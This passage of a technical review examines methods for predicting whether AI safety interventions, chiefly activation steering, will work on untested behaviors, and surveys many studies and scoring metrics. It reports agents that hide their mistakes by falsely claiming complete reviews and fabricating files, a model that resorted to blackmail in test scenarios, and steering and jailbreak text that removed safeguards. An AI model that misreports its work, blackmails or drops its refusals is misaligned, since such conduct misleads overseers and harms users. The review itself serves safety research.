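# Predicting in advance whether a safety intervention will work on a new behavior

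## What is being predicted and how predictions are scored

A safety intervention is a change to a language model, or to its internal state while it runs, that aims to make its output safer. Developers test each intervention on a limited list of behaviors, but deployed models end up in situations outside that list. Predicting whether an intervention will work on a new behavior means estimating a test's result without running the full test. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it addresses related questions, such as whether further training will make a model worse or whether a developer can push a model into a certain writing style.

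Suppose a developer has an intervention that reduced flattery in an AI assistant, along with several other faults, such as agreeing with users' false claims. The assistant also works as an agent that reads files, uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. The developer needs to know whether the same intervention will stop the assistant from hiding its own mistakes, which nobody has tested. To test this directly, the developer would have to build tasks on which the assistant is likely to make mistakes, run them many times with and without the intervention, and check each of the assistant's final reports against what it actually did. A predictor is any method that estimates the result without running the full evaluation.

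Hiding mistakes is a problem in current agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that agents guessed results, substituted other sources for ones they could not reach, and fabricated files. Attempts to fix this with prompts helped only a little.

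A fix for either flattery or concealment may not help with the other, even if both are ways of pleasing the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which compared flattery with agreement to false claims. Both are usually called "sycophancy", but changing either one had little effect on the other. Pushing the open model Qwen3-30B toward false agreement moved the rate of false agreement by 16.6 percentage points on average and the most affected of the other behaviors by 1.0. The separation was weaker in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where a push toward flattery moved flattery by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9.

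This evidence is of limited use to the developer because Vennemeyer and colleagues did not study concealment, and their main experiment increased flattery and false agreement, while the developer wants to reduce faults. They also explain that broad fixes can still work because an intervention built from mixed examples can shift several faults at once, even if the model represents them separately. The developer's success on several faults is therefore compatible with both a common cause and a set of separate effects that happens to leave out concealment.

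### Steering, fine-tuning and unlearning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer receives a long list of numbers for every token, adds to it and passes the result to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and they change with the prompt. The weights, which determine what each layer computes, stay fixed unless someone trains the model further.

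Steering changes a model's activations but not its weights. The developer usually starts with two sets of texts, one that shows a trait and one that does not, runs both through the model, and averages each set's activations at a chosen layer. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, *v*. While the model writes, the developer adds a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* at that layer, giving *h* + α*v*. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the trait. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of fictional scenarios. Steering with a vector for desperation raised that rate, and steering with one for calm lowered it.

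Developers first train a model to predict an enormous body of text, then train it to play the part of an assistant. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing the training on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as a thousand conversations in which the assistant gives honest feedback without flattery. The effects can spread well beyond the examples. In the worst case, narrowly flawed data produces broad misbehavior, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

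Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge or abilities. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can go wrong. Under-forgetting means the knowledge resurfaces when a user rephrases the question or asks indirectly. Over-forgetting means the model loses unrelated knowledge too, which is especially hard to rule out because no test covers every fact outside the target. Unlearning is an unlikely tool against flattery, which is more a habit than a body of knowledge, but a developer who used it would face the same uncertainty about untested cases.

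### What is new about a new behavior

A predictor can be applied to a new behavior, a new setting, or a new model or dataset. Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the others.

A new behavior is one that played no part in developing or testing the intervention. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to testing prediction on new behaviors. They trained a predictor of steering success on some concepts and tested it on 30 held-out ones. But their concepts include using emojis, writing in capitals, asking a clarifying question and adopting the persona of a caring peer. A reader can recognize most of these from the model's output alone, and none requires comparing what the model did with what it reported.

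In a new setting, the behavior stays the same but the circumstances change. Developers usually tune steering in short chats and then use the model as an agent. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) measured the effect of refusal-related vectors across a range of strengths in both settings. As an agent, Gemma-3-12B reached half of its full effect at 62% of the strength it needed in chat. Llama-3.1-8B needed about a fifth more strength as an agent, although the uncertainty range for that shift includes zero in one of the paper's secondary analyses. A strength tuned in chat can therefore be too high or too low for an agent, depending on the model.

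Some predictions concern a familiar behavior in a new model or dataset. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this type in *Alignment Forecasting*, though it tests predictions of whether fine-tuning will cause harm, not whether a safety intervention will work. They trained forecasters on results from 12 weaker models and tested them on five stronger ones with unfamiliar datasets, but kept the same 16 failure modes throughout. One input to their best forecaster is how often the failure in question appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs, which is unavailable for a behavior that nobody has tested.

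The developer with the flattery fix faces both a new behavior and a new setting, because flattery tests mostly use chat, while the worst concealment occurs in long agent tasks. Applying the fix to the next version of the model would add the third kind of novelty.

### Three outcomes, and when to predict them

The simplest result to predict is whether the target behavior changes, but an intervention can also change other behaviors or ruin output quality. For example, an intervention that stops an assistant from hiding mistakes might also make it confess to mistakes it never made, or write nonsense. In either case, a count of hidden mistakes would make the intervention look very successful.

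*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) shows that a side effect can be easy to miss. Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method with an explicit step to preserve refusal of harmful requests raised compliance on a hard set of harmless requests from 43% to 100%. The safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. A developer who checked only the target behavior and this obvious neighboring one would have approved the intervention. But when jailbreak text (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards) was placed before the harmful requests, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.30.

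Collapse happens when steering is too strong. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 different behaviors and found that as steering strength increases, the trait grows stronger, peaks and then fades, while coherence keeps falling. Across their trials, steered answers averaged 49 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for answers to ordinary prompts that asked for the same behavior. Fan and colleagues found the same rise and fall, and they label each attempt as no effect, success or collapse. Their average success rates ran from about 11% to 23% depending on model and method, but those averages include many strengths that were too weak or too strong. An answer counts as a success if it is coherent and shows the intended concept, so the label doesn't measure damage to other behaviors.

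Prediction would take the least work if it came before anyone runs the modified model, ideally from a description of the behavior alone. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists that as a long-term goal. Existing methods need more information, such as the geometry of a steering vector or the dataset for a planned fine-tuning run. Chen and colleagues' best forecaster uses both the dataset and the original model's answers to 200 multiple-choice questions about the failure, so someone must already have written a test for that failure.

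Other predictions come after a brief run. The developer can run a few of the real tasks as a small pilot. Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens, compare its activations with those of the unsteered model on the same text, and predict the outcome of the full answer. They studied short chat answers, which suit a prediction from early tokens. An agent's misleading report comes at the end of a long task, after the agent has skipped the file or got the calculation wrong, and the first six tokens may contain little sign of that.

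### Scoring a predictor

The table below uses invented numbers. A developer has 100 interventions, each aimed at a behavior outside its original tests. A predictor passes or flags each one, and the developer then evaluates all 100 directly to check the predictions.

| | Predictor passes it | Predictor flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention works | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| Intervention fails | 7 | 3 | 10 |
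| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The predictor is right in 91 of 100 cases but misses seven of the ten failures. Each of those seven is a false pass: the predictor expected the intervention to work, and it did not. The failure rate after a pass is 7 out of 95, or 7.4%. A developer needs this rate to decide whether to skip a test, and it is only a little better than the 10% that would come from passing every case. Passing every case would also be 90% accurate. Accuracy can mislead in the same way on real data. In Chen and colleagues' test set, the failure appears in about 22% of cases, so a forecaster that always predicts no failure is right about 78% of the time.

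Balanced accuracy removes that advantage. It averages the share of working interventions that the predictor passes (88 of 90) and the share of failing ones that it flags (3 of 10). For the predictor in the table, this average is 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues remove the same advantage by resampling their test set so that half of the cases are failures.

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class of outcome, with every class counted equally regardless of size. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. For a given class, precision is the share of the predictor's calls that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. In the table, F1 is 0.95 for working interventions and 0.40 for failures, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.68. Fan and colleagues report about 0.7 on unseen concepts, but the two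 scores are not directly comparable because their study has three classes and a different mix of outcomes. Their predictor is also much better at spotting failures than the invented one. It recognized at least 87% of the collapses and 68–77% of the attempts with no effect. Still, a predictor with a macro-F1 near 0.7 can miss most failures.

Many predictors produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the results. It is +1 when the orders are the same, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Bas and Novak checked whether steering works better when the two sets of examples used to build a steering vector lie further apart. Across 50 behaviors, the rank correlation was −0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*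 (2026) reports +0.945 for a different measure in a preliminary demonstration on refusal.

AUROC applies when the outcome is yes or no. It is the chance that the predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses rank correlation to score predictions of how strongly an internal feature must be steered before the steering takes effect, and AUROC to score how well features are sorted into steerable and hard to steer. The definition of a positive case varies between studies. In *Look Before You Steer* it is a feature that steers easily, and in Chen and colleagues' benchmark it is a failure that appears after fine-tuning. With either measure, the developer still has to decide how high a score counts as a pass.

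If the predictor gives probabilities, the Brier score is the average squared gap between each probability *p* and the result *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Calibration is a narrower measure of whether events happen as often as forecast. For example, events given a 20% forecast should happen about 20% of the time. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but useless by always giving the base rate (how often the outcome occurs across all cases).

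Good ranking does not guarantee good probabilities either. Chen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-5.6 Sol the same four signals that their own trained forecaster uses. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched the trained forecaster on AUROC (0.785 versus 0.801), but its Brier score was worse (0.206 versus 0.134; lower is better). It would have had a better Brier score, roughly 0.17, if it had answered every question with the base rate of about 22%.

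The base rate also limits how well a predictor's record on one behavior applies to another. Suppose the predictor in the table still passes 98% of the interventions that work and 70% of those that fail, but on a new behavior where half of all interventions fail. Its balanced accuracy stays at 64%, but the failure rate among the interventions it passes rises from 7% to about 42%. Whether either failure rate is low enough to skip the direct evaluation depends on how much harm a failure would do compared with the effort of running the test.

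## Predicting steering success from a model's internal states

Steering is well suited to prediction because a developer can measure the vector and the activations it will change before grading any answers. The predictors that need the least computation use only the examples used to build the vector. Others apply the model's output layer to its intermediate activations, or let the steered model write a few tokens and check what has changed inside it. Nearly all of this work tests whether steering will push a model toward a chosen answer, word or style, and none of it tests whether steering will stop an agent from hiding its mistakes.

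### Agreement among the training examples

The same method produces a strong steering vector for one behavior and a useless one for another. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied whether the examples used to build the vector explain the difference. They used Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets, each about one behavior or attitude, such as resisting shutdown, seeking wealth or holding a religious belief. Every question has two possible answers, only one of which matches the behavior. Joschka Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers the same experiments in more detail.

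To build a vector, the researchers append the matching answer to question *i* and record the activations *a*ᵢ⁺ at layer 13. They do the same with the other answer to get *a*ᵢ⁻. The difference is δᵢ = *a*ᵢ⁺ − *a*ᵢ⁻, and the steering vector is the average difference over *N* = 250 questions:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ δᵢ

Subtracting one group's average from the other's would give the same vector, but the pairs also show how closely the individual examples match it.

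The researchers then asked the model 500 new questions with and without steering. For each question, they took the logit of the matching answer (the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability) and subtracted the logit of the other answer. Steering backfired on a question if it lowered this difference. This happened for about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual datasets.

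One predictor is the average cosine similarity between the differences and the vector:

agreement = (1/*N*) Σ (δᵢ · *v*) / (‖δᵢ‖ ‖*v*‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. When agreement is high, adding *v* moves the activations for most questions in roughly the direction of their own pair's difference. When it is low, the differences partly cancel in the average, which leaves a short vector that fits few of the examples. In Braun's thesis, a typical difference is about twice as long as *v* in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Since the differences within a dataset have similar lengths, agreement is roughly the inverse of that ratio, or about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least.

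The other predictor is how well the two kinds of example separate along the vector. The researchers project every activation onto the line through the two group averages and compute the discriminability index:

*d*′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

A *d*′ of 3 means the averages are three standard deviations apart, with little overlap between the groups. The groups separate fully in the easily steered datasets but overlap in the others, so shifting every activation by the same amount along the line leaves many of those in the overlapping datasets on the wrong side.

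Across the 36 datasets, both measures have statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect of steering and with the share of questions on which it backfires. However, with 36 datasets, a rank correlation only has to reach about 0.33 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Braun and colleagues also did not set a cut-off on some datasets and test it on the rest, so their results do not show how often steering fails on datasets that pass a cut-off.

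The pattern has clear exceptions. Braun also measured how closely a vector built from a small sample matches the one built from the full dataset, and this match tends to be closer when agreement is higher. The dataset ranked 32nd of 36 for steerability scores 0.90 on this measure, the same as the top-ranked dataset, so a developer who relied on the measure alone would have wrongly trusted the lower-ranked dataset's vector.

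A more serious problem is that a developer can raise the agreement score by changing the training prompts, without making the behavior any easier to steer. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some of which instruct the model to show or avoid the behavior. With instructions alone, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs usually gave almost the same vector as the full dataset. But these vectors steered no better than the others, and all seven kinds backfired on 29–43% of questions. Scores from different prompt formats are therefore not comparable. However, every test question used the plain format, which may have favored vectors built from it. Braun thinks the real obstacle is how the model represents the behavior, which may affect both agreement and steerability.

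Bas and Novak found no link between separation and steering success across 50 behaviors. This is compatible with the findings above because the measures differ. Bas and Novak describe their separation score in one place as a distance between activations and in another as a gap in trait scores. Neither version divides by the spread within each group, as *d*′ does, or checks whether the examples point the same way. They also graded open-ended answers, which is a harder test than a choice between A and B. Their result does rule out trusting a vector just because its two sets of examples are far apart.

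For the developer with the flattery fix, most of the effort in using these predictors would go into writing examples. Braun found that about 150 pairs give a stable vector for most datasets. Each pair for concealment would need one report that hides a mistake and one that admits it, and writing those pairs is a good part of the work of building a direct test.

### Applying the output layer early

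Clear separation inside the model does not guarantee that steering will change what the model writes. In Braun's thesis, a trained classifier found a direction that separated the two groups almost completely even in datasets where steering worked poorly. Jayadev Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports a more extreme case in the open model Gemma-2-2B, where a trained classifier identified the concept with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers did nothing. The model represents each token with 2,304 numbers, so a classifier can nearly always find some way to separate two groups.

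Billa uses the model's own output layer instead. Normally the model applies it only once, to the activations from the last layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, an existing technique, applies it to the activations from an earlier layer to see which token the model would choose if it stopped there. Linear accuracy is the share of prompts for which that token is already correct:

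*A*_lin(ℓ) = (1/*N*) Σ 1[argmax(*W* · Norm(*h*ᵢ)) = *t*ᵢ]

Here *h*ᵢ is the activation for prompt *i* at layer ℓ, Norm is the model's final rescaling step, *W* is the output matrix, and *t*ᵢ is the correct next token, such as "France" for the prompt "Paris is the capital of". The bracket equals 1 if *t*ᵢ is the highest-scoring token and 0 otherwise. The measure needs no training and adds about 10% to the compute needed to run the prompts once.

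The argument for why this should predict steering is short. Write *C*(*h*) for the scores that the output layer assigns to an activation *h*. If the output layer is roughly linear, then

*C*(*h* + *v*) ≈ *C*(*h*) + *C*(*v*)

so the effect of steering on each token depends on *C*(*v*), the scores the output layer gives to the steering vector itself. If *C*(*v*) is high for the target token, steering makes that token more likely. If it is high for unrelated tokens, steering produces unrelated changes. A high *A*_lin means that the concept already lines up with the output layer, so a vector built from it probably will too. The approximation leaves out whatever the layers in between do to *v*, so it is a reason to expect a correlation and no more than that. Billa checked it by measuring *C*(*v*) for the target token directly, which gave rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 with the steering effect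 on three models.

To explain failures, Billa adds a second measure, *A*_mlp. It is the accuracy after a small neural network, trained for the purpose, has corrected the activation before it reaches the output layer. The two measures define three regimes:

| *A*_mlp | *A*_lin | Billa's interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept is absent at this layer | No steering method works |
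| High | Low | The concept is present but not lined up with the output | Difference-of-means steering fails; other methods might work |
| High | High | The concept is lined up with the output | Difference-of-means steering works |

At the best layer, Gemma-2-2B's output layer alone gets 28% of the geography questions right, and adding the trained correction raises this to 100%. The prediction for the top row is too strong for the evidence, because a concept may be present even if one small network fails to find it.

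Billa's main test uses 24 families of concepts designed to be comparable. Each family has two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia or hot and cold, with about 22 items per answer and the same kind of prompt templates. Billa measures success as the largest rise in the target token's probability from steering at any layer. The rank correlation between peak *A*_lin and this rise is 0.86 on three models, 0.90 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.91 on Llama-3.1-8B.

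Part of that correlation comes from concepts with *A*_lin near zero, where steering does nothing. Among families with a peak *A*_lin above 0.1, the correlation stays between 0.84 and 0.93 on three of the models but drops to about 0.5 on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, with only 9 to 14 families left on each.

Billa also proposes a rule. Below a peak *A*_lin of 0.05, steering will have a negligible effect, and above 0.1 it is likely to be viable. The results for the individual families on Gemma-2-2B, one of the models used to set these thresholds, make it possible to count the errors:

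| Peak *A*_lin | Families | Probability rose by at least 0.01 | Probability rose by at least 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Below 0.05 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The rule is reliable when it predicts failure, at least on this model. When it predicts success, steering still fails for 1 in 12 families if any visible effect counts as success, and for 7 in 12 if the target has to gain ten percentage points. The family that fails by both standards is odd and even numbers, which gains less than one point despite a respectable *A*_lin of 0.27. The target word ranks below 13,000th among the tokens that this family's steering vector favors, so the vector does not point at the target. The failure count is slightly uncertain because Billa reports the he/she family's gain as 15 points in one place and 1 point in another.

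When Billa compared a more varied set of concepts, including arithmetic, capitals, sequences of days and analogies, the rank correlation was only 0.18 and not significant (*p* = 0.54). That *p*-value implies roughly 14 comparisons, too few to rule out a relationship. Billa attributes the weak correlation to differences in the number of possible answers, the size of the example sets and the form of the prompts, which hide the relationship. This is plausible, since the relationship appears when these factors are held constant.

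But a developer choosing among safety behaviors cannot hold these factors constant. Flattery, concealment and refusal differ in all of them and more, so comparing these behaviors is much more like the varied set than the controlled one. Safety behaviors also lack a correct next token. For example, an agent can hide a mistake by leaving out a sentence, and no single word's probability would reveal the omission. Billa suggests measuring *A*_lin at each step of an answer, using only the first token, or adding up the probability of all suitable tokens, but leaves systematic tests of these options to future work. The correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 is best treated as evidence for the mechanism rather than as an estimate of accuracy on a new safety behavior.

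The one safety-related demonstration concerns refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Refusal has no single correct token, so Billa replaced *A*_lin with the accuracy of separating harmful from harmless prompts. The correlation of 0.945 covers only eight layers of one model on one behavior, so it is evidence about where to steer, not about which behaviors will respond. The steering also removed refusal, so the model gave advice on shoplifting.

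Using *A*_lin to choose a layer is more modest, and the evidence for it is better. Researchers often steer at the middle layer by default. On Gemma-2-2B, adding a "Paris" vector at the middle layer left answers about London unchanged, while adding it at the layer with the highest *A*_lin made the model place Big Ben in Paris. Across five families, steering at the layer with the highest *A*_lin matched or nearly matched the best result from trying all 26 layers, as long as the final layer was excluded. For geography, the final layer had the highest *A*_lin, but steering there produced only 0.1% of the best possible effect.

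The measurement also carries over between models to some extent. *A*_lin on Qwen2.5-1.5B had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the steering effect on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.88 with the effect on Qwen2.5-7B. Across all the pairs of models that Billa tried, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.88. A developer could use the small model to rule out concepts that are unlikely to work before testing the rest on the large one. These figures come from the same controlled families, so they show transfer to a new model but not to a new kind of behavior.

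### Predicting from the first few tokens

*A*_lin is computed before the model is steered, whereas Fan and colleagues observe how the vector affects the activations during steering. They steered three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B) toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts. They built each vector in two ways, as a difference of means and as the direction found by a trained linear classifier, or probe, and tried 45 strengths of the first and 18 of the second. The resulting dataset, ASTEER, contains 1.42 million answers. GPT-5-nano labeled each answer as no effect, success or collapse, and its labels agreed well with human annotators on a sample of 600 (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83).

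SteerBoost predicts whether steering will result in no effect, success or collapse. It compares the steered model's activations *h*̃ at several layers with the unsteered model's activations *h* on the same opening tokens, so any difference comes from steering. It measures how far the activations have moved, how closely the movement *h*̃ − *h* follows the steering vector *v*, how closely *h*̃ itself lines up with *v*, and how these quantities change from token to token. A series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, makes the prediction from these measurements, the steering strength and the length of *v*.

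The direction of the movement was more informative than its size. With difference-of-means vectors, the trees gave more than 75% of the measurements' total weight to those from the first two tokens, so most of the useful information is available almost immediately.

Fan and colleagues trained SteerBoost on 120 concepts and held out 30. The table gives its macro-F1 on new prompts for the training concepts, on the held-out concepts, and on the held-out concepts when its only inputs are the steering strength and the length of the vector.

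| Model | Type of vector | Familiar concepts | Held-out concepts | Held-out, strength and length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Difference of means | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Probe | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Probe | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Probe | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

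The last column is the baseline, because very weak steering usually does nothing and very strong steering usually ruins the answer, regardless of the concept. Using the activations adds 7 to 17 points to that baseline. SteerBoost's scores drop moderately from familiar to held-out concepts, but less than those of a simple classifier trained on a single activation, which loses 9 to 13 points.

However, Fan and colleagues picked the held-out concepts at random from the same pool of 150 as the training concepts, and many concepts in that pool are very similar. For example, answering with exactly three bullet points and answering with exactly five are separate concepts, as are mentioning physics and mentioning mathematics, and writing in Chinese, in Japanese and in Korean. Four-fifths of the pool was in the training set, so many held-out concepts probably had a similar concept there. Macro-F1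 could be a good deal lower on a behavior unlike any in the training set.

SteerBoost's most common error was predicting no effect for attempts that succeeded, which it did for 20–37% of them. This error may lead a developer to discard a usable setting, but it does no harm. The dangerous error is predicting success for an attempt that fails. SteerBoost's recall figures imply that it did this for at most 32% of the attempts with no effect and 13% of the collapses, and the true rates are lower because some of the misclassified attempts will have received the other failure label.

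Even so, when few attempts succeed, failures could make up a large share of those SteerBoost passes. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 20 succeed, 40 have no effect and 40 collapse. At the weakest recall rates, SteerBoost would pass up to 18 of the 80 failures and at most 16 of the 20 successes. In that worst case, more than half of the attempts it passes would fail, though the true rate is probably lower.

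Fan and colleagues use SteerBoost to find a strength that works, a task in which false passes matter less. For each prompt and concept, the program ranks all the strengths by their predicted chance of success, generates full answers starting with the most promising, and stops when the judge confirms a success. With up to 20 full attempts, this search reaches about 98% of the success rate of trying every strength, while generating about 11% as many tokens. A more sensible baseline, which starts with the weakest strength and works upward until one succeeds, already avoids generating most of those tokens. SteerBoost needs about 40% as many tokens as that baseline.

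This search still tests strengths directly. The predictor is used only to choose which strengths to test first, so a bad prediction wastes one answer. If the developer skipped the direct test and deployed the top-ranked strength, every false pass would reach users.

### Predicting side effects

None of these success measures penalizes side effects. Billa briefly measured them by checking how much steering disturbed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts. Concepts with a higher *A*_lin tended to give more of the intended effect per unit of disturbance, with rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 on three models.

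Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, focused mainly on predicting side effects. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can recognize, and each feature has a direction that a developer can use as a ready-made steering vector. Choosing a feature whose effects are narrow and consistent would avoid some of the damage from steering.

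Duan measured two kinds of side effect. Stability is whether a feature does the same thing in different texts. If Δᵢ is the change that steering makes to the logits in text *i*, and Δ̄ is the average change over *n* texts, then

stability = (1/*n*) Σ |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

and a value near 1 means that every text shifts along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of other features, at a later layer, that move by more than a small threshold, divided by the overall size of the effect. Duan measured both for 300 features in each of four models, from GPT-2-small to Llama-3.1-8B.

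The predictors use only information available before steering. They include how crowded a feature's direction is by similar directions, how often the feature is active, which others tend to be active with it, and how widely it would spread its effect over the vocabulary. The reasoning resembles Billa's. For a small push of strength α along direction *d*, another feature *j* changes by approximately

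Δ*u*ⱼ ≈ α ∇φⱼ(*h*) · *d*

where ∇φⱼ(*h*) is the direction in which feature *j* is most sensitive. A direction that overlaps with many of these will disturb many features.

This worked better than predicting from how often or how strongly a feature activates alone, clearly in three models and weakly in Gemma-2-2B. To test this in practice, Duan trained the predictor on some features, ranked the rest from cleanest to messiest, and steered with features from both ends of the ranking on new texts. In GPT-2-small, the features predicted to be clean did better on both stability and collateral spread. They were reliably better only on stability in Pythia-70M and only on collateral spread in Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-2-2B showed a partial gain on collateral spread. The most useful predictor also changed from model to model, and replacing Llama's dictionary with one four times as large made the benefit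 of screening less stable.

The method carries over to a new model, but the fitted predictor may not. A developer would have to steer with a few hundred features on each new model, and perhaps each new dictionary, to learn what predicts a clean feature. That much work is reasonable for choosing among thousands of features but excessive for checking one intervention. The measures are also only indirectly related to harm, because a feature can disturb very few others and still weaken the one that keeps the model from answering dangerous requests.

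### Which kinds of behavior respond to steering

The easiest way to predict steering success would be from the type of behavior, which requires no access to the model's activations. Bas and Novak compared steering with plain prompting on Llama-3.1-8B and used GPT-4.1 to grade, from 0 to 100, how strongly each answer showed the intended trait.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
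| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviors, such as deception and sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Characters, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen tendencies the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This would help predict whether safety interventions will work, since faults like flattery are tendencies. A developer could also apply the rule from a description of the behavior alone.

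The rule is less reliable than it appears from the table. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, the order partly reversed. Characters and matters of style reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviors had lower peaks and declined earlier. Results also varied within categories. Steering got the model to use double spacing but often did worse than prompting at getting it to write in capitals. In the misaligned group, steering raised hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting, compared with an average gain of 2 for the group.

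Fan and colleagues grouped their concepts by how abstract they are. Surface features such as emojis and punctuation were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7–15% depending on model and method, though a developer might have expected simple formatting rules to be the easiest. Success rates were 13–30% for habits of discourse, such as asking a clarifying question, and 13–27% for personas and topics. These two more abstract groups overlap almost completely, and the success window varied widely between individual concepts, so a developer can predict little about a concept from its group.

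The scores from Bas and Novak are also a limited guide to safety fixes, because they measure how well steering induces a fault, not how well it removes one. Earlier work they cite found that models are often easier to steer in one direction along a trait than in the other. Bas and Novak describe their result for misaligned behaviors as a possible opening for attackers.

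## Whether steering carries over to new settings and behaviors

Developers usually build and tune a steering vector on one model, using one prompt format and short chats. Several studies tested whether vectors that worked under those conditions also worked under different ones. Most of these studies didn't test a way to predict the result in advance, but they show how often a developer would be wrong to assume that success in development will carry over.

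### New prompts

An early broad test came from Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for 40 datasets of two-choice questions in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They steered at seven strengths λ from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the average logit difference *m* between the matching answer and the other answer at each strength, and fitted a straight line:

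*m*(λ) ≈ *m*₀ + *s*λ

The slope *s* is the vector's steerability. A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

Steerability varied widely between questions even under the original prompts. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details. In one dataset the vector worked better when the matching answer was labeled A, and in another when it was labeled B, although the researchers had balanced the labels in the training examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* later linked differences in steerability between datasets to the geometry of the training examples.

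To test transfer, Tan and colleagues added instructions that told the model to show or suppress the behavior, then applied the vector they had built without those instructions. The rank correlation between steerability under the original and changed prompts was 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen, so behaviors that were easy to steer mostly stayed easy. But rank correlation compares only the order of behaviors, and it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect under the new prompts. Steerability did fall on average, especially in Qwen.

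The researchers also looked for a way to predict the loss. They divided the transferred vector's steerability by that of a vector built for the new prompt:

relative steerability = *s*(*v*_old, new prompt) / *s*(*v*_new, new prompt)

This ratio had a rank correlation of −0.26 on Llama and −0.46 on Qwen with how differently the unsteered model behaves under the two prompts, so vectors carried over somewhat better when the model already behaved similarly under both. The relationship is weak, and it is inconvenient because developers mostly want steering for behavior the model does not already show.

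### From chat to agents

Moving from chat to agent work is a much bigger change than adding a few instructions. Nearly all steering evaluations use a single prompt and answer, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Pinto steered six open models to raise or lower refusal, giving them the same instructions in a chat and in an agent setup with several turns and dummy tools.

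A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the steering strength. It is typically S-shaped. Weak steering has little effect, but as the strength increases, the effect rises quickly and then levels off. The midpoint is the strength at which the effect is halfway between its starting and final levels. If the midpoint is lower in the agent than in chat, the agent needs less steering for the same result.

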